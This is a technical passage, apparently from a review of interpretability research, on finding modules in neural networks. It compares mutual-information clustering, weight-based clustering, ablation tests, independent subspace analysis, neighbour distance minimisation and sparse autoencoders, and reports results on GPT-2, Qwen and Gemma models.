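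Range-independent sources can have very high MI. For example, two balanced on/off sources that agree on 99% of inputs share 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. All four combinations still occur, so the theorem predicts separate neurons for them. A clustering algorithm that used MI would almost certainly group those neurons together and miss the separation.

In experiments, the theorem correctly predicted which datasets led to modular autoencoders, while the total correlation of the sources did not. For one dataset, removing a single point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

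Dorrell and colleagues then tested the same idea in nonlinear networks with rectified linear units, penalising large activations and weights. One network saw an image with a single lit pixel and reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden layer used separate neurons for them. Removing extreme combinations of answers from the data made neurons increasingly respond to both, whereas removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing enough extreme combinations to produce the same MI.

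Another experiment used recurrent networks trained to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. The networks used separate neurons for position and reward even as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, and mixed the two only when every room was of this kind.

These results depend on the assumptions. Without the penalties and the ban on negative activations, the pixel network did not separate its two answers even when they were independent. Rectified linear units and penalties on large weights are common in machine learning, but penalties on activations are less common. Requiring perfect reconstruction also gives rare inputs too much influence. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best representation ignored very unlikely points. In the example above,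 each of the two combinations in which the sources disagree makes up only 0.5% of inputs, so a real network might treat the sources as one.

Their work also suggests a better way to use conditioning. To score modularity, they measure the MI between a neuron and each source, given all the other sources. This score is not automatically zero, because the other sources, unlike the network's input, don't determine the answer. A duck neuron would score highly for ducks and, if it responds only to ducks, zero for shadows.

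However, conditional MI requires the researcher to know all of the sources. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded only one object's position. When they left the third object out of the analysis, its neurons appeared to encode a mixture of the other two. Conditional MI can therefore test a proposed list of variables, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network doesn't have that list.

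### Groups found from the weights

The weights record which neurons can send signals to which others, so a method based on them avoids the common-cause problem. Two tracks with no connection between them stay apart however often ducks cast shadows. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link and used spectral clustering to divide networks into 12 groups. Their score, the normalised cut or n-cut, adds up the fraction of each group's link strength that leads outside it. Dividing by 12 gives the average fraction. As a baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the analysis. The averages for some of their networks were:

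| Network | Strength leading outside, trained | Strength leading outside, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Digit classifier, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Network that memorised random images, pruned | 73% | 76% |
| VGG, small photographs, pruned | 68% | 30% |
| VGG, small photographs, pruned, with dropout | 53% | 66% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
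| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |

All but one of these networks divide more cleanly than their shuffled versions. The differences are statistically clear, but most are small. In the pruned digit classifier, about three-quarters of the groups' link strength still goes outside the group, so studying one group in isolation would leave out most of its connections. The one network that divides less cleanly than its shuffled versions is a VGG, a type of convolutional network, and the difference there is large.

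Networks trained to match 3,000 images of pure noise to arbitrary labels are a useful control because the task has no obvious subtasks. All ten such networks trained without dropout learned every label and divided more cleanly than their shuffled versions. Networks trained on 60,000 such images failed to learn them and did not divide more cleanly than their shuffled versions. This structure therefore seems to come with successful fitting, even on a task like this. Mostafa and Mondal's random-label networks could not provide this control.

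Filan and colleagues also tested whether independent subtasks make the weights more modular. They put two digits side by side and trained networks either to add two unrelated digits and report the last digit of the sum, or to name a digit that appeared on both sides. The addition task lets a network process the two sides separately before combining them. In pruned networks trained on addition, 70% of connection strength led outside groups, compared with 77% after shuffling. For the matching task, the figures were 74% and 75%. With images of clothing, addition's advantage over matching was much smaller.

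Mutual information would probably show the same pattern here, since the two sides carry independent digits in the addition task and the same digit, which is 3.3 bits of information, in the matching task. But a second experiment went against the hypothesis. Networks trained both to recognise digits and to count lines scored between networks trained on only one of the tasks. If they had formed separate regions for the two kinds of image, they should have divided more cleanly than either.

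Dropout complicates weight-based scores as well. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* earlier reported almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout. Lange and colleagues suggest that the near-copies they found may explain this effect.

In the ablation experiments described earlier, Hod and colleagues also compared groups based on weights with groups based on correlations, and neither method was clearly better across all their networks. They gave each network a score that averages 0.98 for random groups and is higher when unusually many groups are important. A digit classifier scored 2.13 with weight-based groups and 1.46 with correlation-based ones, while a convolutional digit classifier scored higher with correlation-based groups (1.73) than with weight-based ones (1.29).

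The groups did not specialise in particular classes. In most conditions, removing one harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. When Hod and colleagues generated images to excite a whole group at once, real groups usually responded more strongly than random ones, which was better evidence of specialisation. The effect was largest for correlation-based groups in a classifier of small photographs. This is partly built into the method, because neurons with correlated activations tend to respond to the same images.

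*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that the parts of a network specialise more in function when the weights divide them more cleanly, but that a network can have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. Only very sparse connections between the parts ensured that they specialised.

In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried to force neurons into separate groups during training. In an ordinary image classifier, the best division into two groups they found kept only about 60% of the squared weight within the groups, compared with 50% by chance. They then rewarded networks for keeping more of the weight within groups. They assigned neurons to these groups arbitrarily, because starting from better groups brought no lasting benefit. A small transformer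 still learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate groups.

The groups were tested by switching off one at a time and by switching off all but one. In the modular image classifier, one group was both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in ordinary classifiers also specialised in particular classes. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by category with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse. Adding modularity to the weights therefore did not make the groups more specialised.

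Training for modularity also made circuits smaller, which makes them easier to study even if the groups don't correspond to recognisable tasks. After automated pruning removed the connections that a class did not need, the circuits in ordinary image classifiers had 61% more parameters on average than those in modular ones. The reward directly penalised less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so Golechha and colleagues conclude that the network had probably reorganised its computation.

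### Testing groups by what they impair

Activations, weights and even MI under intervention don't show what the network uses a group for. A more direct test is to ablate the group and measure several abilities. Ablating the duck track should ruin the duck count and leave the shadow count intact, while ablating the shadow track should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Finding only one of these effects is weaker evidence, because almost any damage might impair a difficult task before an easy one.

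The choice of tasks partly determines which modules this test can find. The network that checks whether two-digit numbers are divisible by seven gives only one answer, and ablating either digit's group ruins that answer. If the network also had to report each digit, testing those reports separately might distinguish the groups.

Some groups of neurons in language models are at least partly separable by function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in six models, then replaced their activations with values from other inputs. Replacing the activations of the neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Neurons for the other domains were less selective. Because the experiment selected neurons by their importance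 to a known task, it does not show that unsupervised clustering would find these groups.

The communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B come closer, because no one specified their functions in advance. Their method groups neurons by their influence on the output rather than by shared information. The full community containing the six neurons that favour vowels after "an" passed the ablation tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Removing six random neurons instead left most predictions almost unchanged. Bushnaq, who co-wrote the 2022 posts on MI under intervention, also co-wrote this work.

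The groups found by the two MI-based systems described earlier were not tested this way. A fair test would compare them with random groups and with groups based on downstream effects. If they failed, the problem could be either the particular groups or the choice of single neurons as the units to group. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports that, in recurrent networks with tanh units, ablating sets of neurons produced no double dissociation between two tasks, but ablating subspaces produced a clear one.

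## Splitting activation space into independent subspaces

In the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, the effect of an ablation depended on the choice of coordinates. The networks performed two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers scored how selectively a pair of ablations impaired the two tasks. In tanh networks, ablating the neurons most specialised for each task scored 0.00, and an algorithm that searched for better sets of neurons reached only 0.08. Rotating the activation space before choosing coordinates to ablate raised the score to 0.37, and a linear map that could also stretch the space raised it to 0.47. In softplus networks, ablating sets of neurons scored 0.59 without any such transformation.

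Saha and colleagues needed labelled tasks to find the right rotation. With mutual information (MI), we can look without labels for a rotation whose coordinates fall into groups that are as independent of each other as possible.

### How rotation creates shared information

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent variables that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, so they share 0 bits. Rotating them by 45° gives two new coordinates, a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The four equally likely cases are:

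| s₁ | s₂ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

This is essentially the earlier case of two neurons that carry the sum and the difference of two independent features. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, but they share 1 bit of information because a is zero exactly when b is nonzero.

At most other angles they share more. At 30°, for example, each coordinate takes four different values, so either one is enough to identify both s₁ and s₂, and they share the full 2 bits. (With noisy activations, the figure would rise gradually with the angle instead of jumping.)

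Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, so it can't undo the rotation here, where the variance is the same in every direction. Finding the right angle requires a measure of dependence that captures more than correlation.

### Independent components and independent subspaces

Independent component analysis (ICA) addresses this problem by assuming that the data are x = As, where s is a list of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix that mixes them. The data determine the sources, apart from their order and scale, as long as at most one source is Gaussian (Cunningham, 2026, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*).

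Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so every rotated pair of coordinates is also independent, and nothing in the data distinguishes the original pair. Unequal variances don't help, because the unknown matrix could have produced them by stretching the cloud. The ±1 variables form the corners of a square, whose orientation is visible in the data.

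ICA can't recover more sources than there are dimensions, so it can't handle superposition. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is more flexible because each source can be a vector. *Information Theoretical Estimators Toolbox* (2014) describes ISA as a cocktail party problem with independent groups. Given recordings from several microphones in a room, ICA would separate the individual speakers, while ISA would separate groups of speakers who respond to each other.

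A common way to solve ISA is to run ICA and then group the resulting components. Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, chose the grouping that maximised dependence within groups. For a fixed set of components, the identity for total correlation implies that this also minimises dependence between groups. They drew 2,000 samples from six three-dimensional shapes, mixed the 18 coordinates with a random matrix, and recovered the six original subspaces.

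They knew that every subspace had three dimensions. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* proposes grouping components by their pairwise mutual information when the dimensions are unknown. The paper warns that pairwise dependence is not always enough to recover the subspaces, although algorithms that rely on it often work well in practice.

### Features that cannot occur together

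Huang and Hahn (2025) pursue a similar goal in language models in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), starts from an assumption about which features a network superposes.

Some features exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "cat", so among the thousands of features that could represent the previous token, only one is on at a time. These features can share a few dimensions with little harm, since superposed features interfere only when several are on. But the previous token and the topic of the text are both present at once, so representing them in perpendicular directions would prevent interference between them. If networks do this, each group of mutually exclusive features has its own subspace, with superposition within subspaces but not between them.

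Huang and Hahn checked this in a toy network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, every feature direction in one group was perpendicular to every feature direction in the other. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the reconstruction left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

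The separation was weaker under two other conditions. When each group was inactive on 75% of inputs, features from different groups rarely occurred together and their directions overlapped somewhat. When four groups had to fit into ten dimensions, the network superposed the two groups whose individual features were rarest. Both conditions seem likely in a language model, which has to represent many things that are only occasionally relevant, so its groups are probably only approximately perpendicular.

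### A rotation, a loss and a rule for merging

NDM learns a matrix R that rotates and possibly reflects the activation space without changing distances. It turns each activation h into ĥ = Rh and cuts the new coordinates into blocks, each of which is a candidate subspace. For GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each. R starts as the identity matrix, so each block is initially a set of neurons.

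Training then adjusts R to bring each activation closer to its nearest neighbour within each block. The loss is

L(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n that lies in block s, and n* is the activation closest to it in that block.

Suppose a block contains one group of 20 mutually exclusive features. Its points lie along 20 lines, one for each feature, and each point usually has a close neighbour on the same line. If the block mixes two such groups, a close neighbour has to match in both features, and there are 400 possible combinations. Close neighbours are then much rarer, and the loss is higher.

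The ±1 variables show how the loss depends on the angle of the axes. This example has four activations, one for each row of the table, and two one-dimensional blocks. At the correct angle, in each block, every activation has the same value as another, so the loss is 0. As the axes turn, the loss rises to 1.79 at about 27° and then falls to 1.41 at 45°, where two of the four values in each block coincide. Gradient descent that starts close to 45° would therefore settle at this wrong angle.

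The last step sets the number and size of the subspaces. After an initial period of training, Huang and Hahn regularly estimated the MI between every pair of blocks with the nearest-neighbour (KSG) estimator. They normalised it by dividing by the blocks' total number of dimensions, a rough stand-in for their entropy. They merged pairs whose normalised MI exceeded a threshold (0.04 in the best GPT-2 run), only a few at a time, and then searched for neighbours in the combined spaces. They stopped when no pair exceeded the threshold. This took about two hours on one H100 GPU for a layer of GPT-2 Small, and eight hours for a layer of a model with about two billion parameters.

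Because the rule compares two blocks at a time, it would not merge three subspaces whose only dependence is an exclusive-or.

### Does the loss measure dependence?

Huang and Hahn offer a second justification that doesn't require mutually exclusive features. A rotation doesn't change the joint entropy of the whole activation, so any reduction in the sum of the blocks' entropies reduces their total correlation by the same amount. Neighbour distances are a way to estimate entropy, because tightly packed points have low entropy. The estimate given by Kraskov and colleagues for a block of d dimensions is

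H ≈ (d/N) Σₙ log εₙ + constant

where εₙ is twice the distance from point n to its neighbour. The NDM loss has neither the logarithm nor the factor d. Huang and Hahn describe the link to total correlation as heuristic, and report that including the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

Leaving it out can change which split has the lowest loss. Suppose that A, B, C and D are uniform variables with ranges of width 10, 2, 0.1 and 1. A and B are centred on zero and always have the same sign, so they share 1 bit, and there is no other dependence. The right way to form two pairs is to put A with B and C with D. With 10,000 activations, the average distances to the nearest neighbour are roughly as follows:

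| Split | First pair | Second pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.0158 | 0.0016 | 0.017 | 0.000025 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.012 | 0.000035 |

The NDM loss is the sum, which is lower for the wrong split. Adding logarithms instead is equivalent to comparing the products, and the product is lower for the right split. The sum fails because the pairs differ in scale, so the pair with the largest distances dominates. Scale varies a lot in practice. For example, the subspaces that Huang and Hahn found in one GPT-2 layer differ in variance by a factor of 16.

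Pál and colleagues show that, within a single block, the sum of plain distances still estimates an entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the block. For a block of 32 dimensions the order is 0.97, close to the order of 1 that corresponds to ordinary entropy. Their formula takes the logarithm of the total distance in a block and multiplies it by d. A loss that applied this formula to each block and then added the results should follow total correlation more closely than the NDM loss does.

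Training considerably reduced the estimated mutual information between subspaces in all the language models that Huang and Hahn tested. This is only modest support for the method, because the KSG estimator relies on neighbour distances, as the training does. Any two subspaces in GPT-2 also have at least 64 dimensions combined, and such estimators often begin to fail at about ten. Huang and Hahn used the first of the estimator's two versions, but Kraskov and colleagues consider the second preferable in very high dimensions.

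They also tried more direct ways of minimising MI, which resemble the suggestions in the 2021 thread. In one, a critic estimated the MI between two subspaces while they trained the rotation to lower it, but the MI measured by KSG hardly fell. In another, two networks learned to predict each subspace from the other while they trained the rotation to make this harder. That worked better, but left much more MI than a version of NDM that repeatedly splits the space in two. This version produces a hierarchy like the one the thread proposed. In preliminary experiments, it took longer to train than merging and gave no better results.

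### Where training got stuck

The toy networks provide the clearest test of NDM because the correct subspaces are known. For the 40 features in 12 dimensions, NDM started with six blocks of two dimensions and merged them into two blocks of six, each of which depended almost entirely on one group of features. It also found the right number and sizes of subspaces for four groups in 12 dimensions. The correct merges were easy to identify in the four-group case, because normalised MI was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs of blocks that belonged together and below 0.03 for all other pairs.

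To get these results, Huang and Hahn had to deal with a rotation that often got stuck with two feature groups in one block. Longer training and different optimiser settings didn't seem to help. So every 3,000 steps they picked a block with a high loss, paired it with another that seemed to contain similar information, and scrambled the two with a random rotation.

This worked less well as the networks grew. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and with 400 features in 64 dimensions, some blocks still mixed groups at the end, and the subspaces were close to the correct ones but not identical. Mixed blocks usually had a higher loss, so the errors seem to come mainly from the optimisation.

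It is unclear how these lessons carry over to language models, which have far more dimensions. Scrambling did not help in preliminary tests on these models, so Huang and Hahn left it out. In the toy networks, it was crucial to look for each neighbour among only four activations, though they could not explain why. In GPT-2, searching among more activations generally worked better, and the best runs used about 410,000.

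### Known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Earlier researchers had worked out two circuits in GPT-2 Small in enough detail to know what information each one moves and where. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

Huang and Hahn used these circuits for five tests. For each test, they chose a place in the network where a piece of information had arrived, but before any later part used it. They ran the model on an altered sentence, copied the activation of one subspace into the run on the original sentence, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They repeated this for every subspace. If one subspace holds the information, it should account for nearly all of the effect.

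They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For S subspaces with effects Δᵢ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of the effect. Since a large subspace may have a large effect just because of its size, they also calculated G after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

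Averaged over all tests and all three versions, NDM scored 0.71, subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 0.56, and the better of two PCA baselines scored 0.38. Blocks of neurons with no rotation scored 0.21, the same as a random rotation, so neurons were no better than arbitrary directions for finding these variables in GPT-2's residual stream.

The scores for each test are listed below in the order unadjusted, per dimension and per unit of variance:

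| Information | Layer | NDM | Clustered SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position of the subject's name | 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position of the subject's name | 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| The subject's name | 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

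For the previous token, one 64-dimensional subspace had an effect of 3.60 on the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and the next largest effect was 0.03. For the starting year, one subspace reduced the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the next reduced it by 5.

NDM lost both layer 8 tests on the unadjusted score. It spread the subject's name over several subspaces and scored 0.50, which falls short of Huang and Hahn's standard. On the position test in that layer, it also lost after adjustment for variance, even to the better PCA baseline, which scored 0.51. The effect itself was fairly concentrated, at 2.31 for one subspace of 32 dimensions and 0.78 for the next. But dividing by variance probably hides much of the first subspace's effect, because its activations are extremely large for the token that marks the end of a text.

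Huang and Hahn chose the settings for NDM using these same tests, which favours it somewhat. That doesn't explain its lead over the SAE clusters, because they chose the clusters' settings the same way and 22 of the 24 NDM configurations beat the best clusters. The choice of texts mattered more. The score fell from 0.71 to about 0.6 when they collected activations from a dataset similar to GPT-2's training data instead of a more varied one.

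### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then read the texts that produced the matching activations. In layer 4, one subspace represented the previous token, another the position in the text, and another the topic. A fourth indicated whether an uncommon token had appeared before, and otherwise represented the current token. Two of the 11 subspaces in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9 had no clear interpretation.

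Five of the layer 4 subspaces represented the current token or the last few tokens in slightly different ways. For the token "John", one indicated a first name and another indicated "John" exactly. These two can't be independent, because anyone who knows that the token is "John" also knows that it is a first name.

The merging rule allows this much overlap. The KSG estimator gives MI in nats, so if Huang and Hahn did not convert it, a threshold of 0.04 per dimension lets two 32-dimensional blocks share up to 3.7 bits without merging. Two 128-dimensional blocks, the size of both subspaces in the "John" example, can share up to 14.8 bits. Identifying one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most 15.6 bits, so the standard for informational modules is loose enough that two large subspaces could both contain nearly everything about the current token and still count as separate.

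### Remembered facts and facts in the text

Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No one had mapped these models' circuits in similar detail, so the researchers used prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. A typical prompt includes the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt.

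They disrupted each source separately. Replacing the name with an invented one in both places prevents recall but still allows copying. Replacing only the first mention makes copying difficult, because the text no longer contains any information about Planck, but still allows recall. They copied the activations in one subspace at a time from these altered runs into the original run, at every position in the text. They used 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, all of whose prizes the models could recall.

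Without any changes, Qwen chose the answer in the text about 60% of the time. Patching one subspace of 256 dimensions (out of 1,536) from the run without usable memory raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the run where copying was difficult left the rate of remembered answers unchanged. By contrast, a subspace of 64 dimensions affected copying but not memory. In Gemma, too, some subspaces had a strong effect in one condition and almost none in the other. In the baselines, including blocks of neurons, random rotations and PCA, subspaces that affected one source tended to affect the other too.

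This is a double dissociation, or close to one, between subspaces that the method found without any information about either source of knowledge. It is better evidence of functional modules than the GPT-2 results, which show where a piece of information is located but not that separate subspaces serve separate abilities.

Huang and Hahn claim only that the subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that they contain the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace might carry the name that the model uses to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before. They also note that a perfect division could include subspaces that serve both mechanisms, and that the mechanisms may be separable only in some layers. They chose the layer through preliminary experiments, picked the best of several settings for each model, and used only prompts about Nobel prizes. The experiment therefore shows that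 NDM can find separate subspaces for these mechanisms, but not how reliably it does so.

### Can patching a subspace mislead?

Most of this evidence comes from patching, which can make a subspace appear important when the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with three neurons. The first follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third follows the input and produces the output.

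Suppose the original input is 1, the replacement is 3, and a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The first neuron moves from 1 to 2, and the second moves from 0 to 1, a value it never normally takes. If the second neuron has twice as much weight on the output as the third, the output changes by 2, just as it would if the researcher had patched the third neuron. The patched direction seems to carry the relevant information, even though neither neuron plays a part in the network's normal computation.

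Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this should not undermine their results. NDM looks for independent subspaces, not for subspaces with large effects when patched. They patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it. And they checked what the subspaces contained by reading examples.

The first reason is the strongest, and it holds in the three-neuron case. The halfway direction and the one perpendicular to it both carry a scaled copy of the first neuron, so they are completely dependent. The NDM loss is also 41% higher for these two directions than for the neurons. But the argument depends on how independent NDM makes the subspaces. If two subspaces still share several bits, patching one of them can produce combinations of values that never occur in normal use.

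*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supports the distinction between looking for independence and looking for effects. It examines why patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a large effect tends to select such parts. NDM fits their description of methods whose objective ignores the effect of the intervention, although Huang and Hahn used patching results to choose its settings.

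The same theorem suggests checking the GPT-2 results by comparing the sum of the subspaces' effects with the effect of patching the whole activation. In the starting-year test, the effects of the 13 subspaces add up to a reduction of 45 percentage points, about two-thirds of it from the leading subspace. If patching the whole activation had a much smaller effect than 45 points, some of the individual effects would probably be artefacts of patching.

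### Do the subspaces have to be perpendicular and fixed?

NDM makes the strong assumption that one rotation can split the activations for every input into perpendicular subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some support for the subspaces being perpendicular. It describes transformers trained on sequences that several independent processes generate together. Varying one process while holding the others fixed reveals the subspace that represents it, and the subspaces for different processes are nearly perpendicular. However, the processes were independent by design, while the variables in ordinary text are not. The higher score that Saha and colleagues got when they allowed stretching also suggests that a pure rotation can miss some of the separation.

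*From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activation space as a collection of regions instead of applying a single division everywhere. Each region has a centre and its own directions of variation around it, so the relevant directions can change from one kind of input to another. This could suit cases like the GPT-2 subspace that represents repetition for some tokens and the token itself for others. The drawback is that a subspace no longer has one meaning across all inputs, a consistency that would let a researcher study a module once and reuse the description.

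## How sparse dictionary learning differs

Huang and Hahn describe a layer of GPT-2 Small with about a dozen subspaces, each of which can hold many features. Sparse dictionary learning instead uses tens of thousands of single directions. Each direction ideally represents one feature, and only a small fraction of them are active on any input. The standard tool for this, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), has become the main unsupervised method for interpreting language models, so it is a natural comparison for grouping.

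### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of these directions, each scaled by one entry of z, plus a constant. It follows the earlier model of an activation as a sum of features, but uses learned directions in place of the unknown true ones.

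The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. Depending on the settings, between 80 and 320 entries were active on a typical token.

An SAE this large could rebuild every activation perfectly without revealing anything. It could, for instance, use two entries per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. The training loss therefore includes a charge for activity:

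L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

A larger α gives sparser activity but a worse reconstruction. Researchers keep each decoder column at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty without making the activity sparser, by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the columns. The penalty also shifts the values of active features. If a single feature with value a is active, the loss is lowest at z = a − α/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature's value.

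Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this type. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

An SAE can also handle superposition. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, suppose the SAE has three dictionary entries, each using one feature's direction for both encoding and decoding. When only one feature is on, the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly.

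### Different questions about the same activations

An SAE identifies the few directions that are active on a given input, while grouping identifies the parts of a layer that vary together over all inputs. In Huang and Hahn's toy network, which has two sets of 20 mutually exclusive features, a perfect SAE would find 40 directions but not show that they form two sets. Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) found the two sets but did not separate the 20 features in each.

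Dependence between entries affects the dictionary an SAE learns, even though the loss has no term that measures it. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are always on together, each with value 1. The sparsity penalty is 2α if they have separate entries but only 1.41α if a single entry points along their sum, so training favours merging them. If the features sometimes occur separately, a large dictionary might include both directions and their sum. The entries therefore depend on the data and the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. Clustering by mutual information (MI) would put two neurons that are always on together in one group but keep them as two neurons.

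| | SAE | Grouping neurons by MI | Splitting space with NDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Thousands of directions, with a value for each on every input | A list of groups of neurons | A rotation and a list of subspaces |
| Time for one layer | About 12 hours on an A100 GPU (Gemma-2-2B) | About 2 hours for 4,096 neurons, at a millisecond per pair | About 8 hours on an H100 GPU (model of similar size) |
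| Superposition | Can separate superposed features if they are sparse | Leaves mixed neurons mixed | Keeps superposed features together in a subspace |
| Left unexplained | The reconstruction error, and how entries relate to each other | What a mixed neuron represents | What the directions within a subspace represent |

None of the three methods needs labels, although someone has to name the results afterwards. The times show that a single SAE does not take especially long to train, but training one for every layer and sparsity setting takes a lot of computation. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

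Researchers usually name an SAE entry after the texts on which it is most active, so the name describes what activates the entry but not what the entry affects. MI has the same limitation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied activation and effect separately by comparing each entry's encoder and decoder directions with the model's token vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, entries in early layers tended to recognise particular input tokens, while entries in late layers tended to promote particular output tokens. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the entries promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as variants of "freeze".

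That fraction depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection. Their ablations are firmer evidence. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off a coherent entry changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparable entry did. Entries that failed the coherence test may serve other functions, such as directing attention in the next layer, which a list of tokens would not show.

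### Independent components and SAEs

In the GPT-2 circuit tests, NDM's subspaces did better than clusters of SAE features. Three other projects also compare SAEs with methods related to grouping. ICA Lens (June 2026), the closest of the three to grouping, applies independent component analysis to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

For each layer, Liu and Han took a million activations, rescaled them so that all directions had equal variance, and searched for the rotation whose coordinates were least Gaussian. This is also a search for independent coordinates. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with a given variance, so a rotation that makes the coordinates less Gaussian lowers the sum of their entropies and therefore their total correlation.

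The search also favours sparse features. Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable with rare extreme values. An on/off feature that is on for 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95. Liu and Han found that SAE directions had much higher kurtosis than random directions, although SAE training does not optimise for this. Their own components had the highest kurtosis.

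When run on raw activations, the standard algorithm converged for only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to ten by scaling every activation vector to the same length and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled. For the remaining layers, they tried again with half as many components, halving the number again if necessary.

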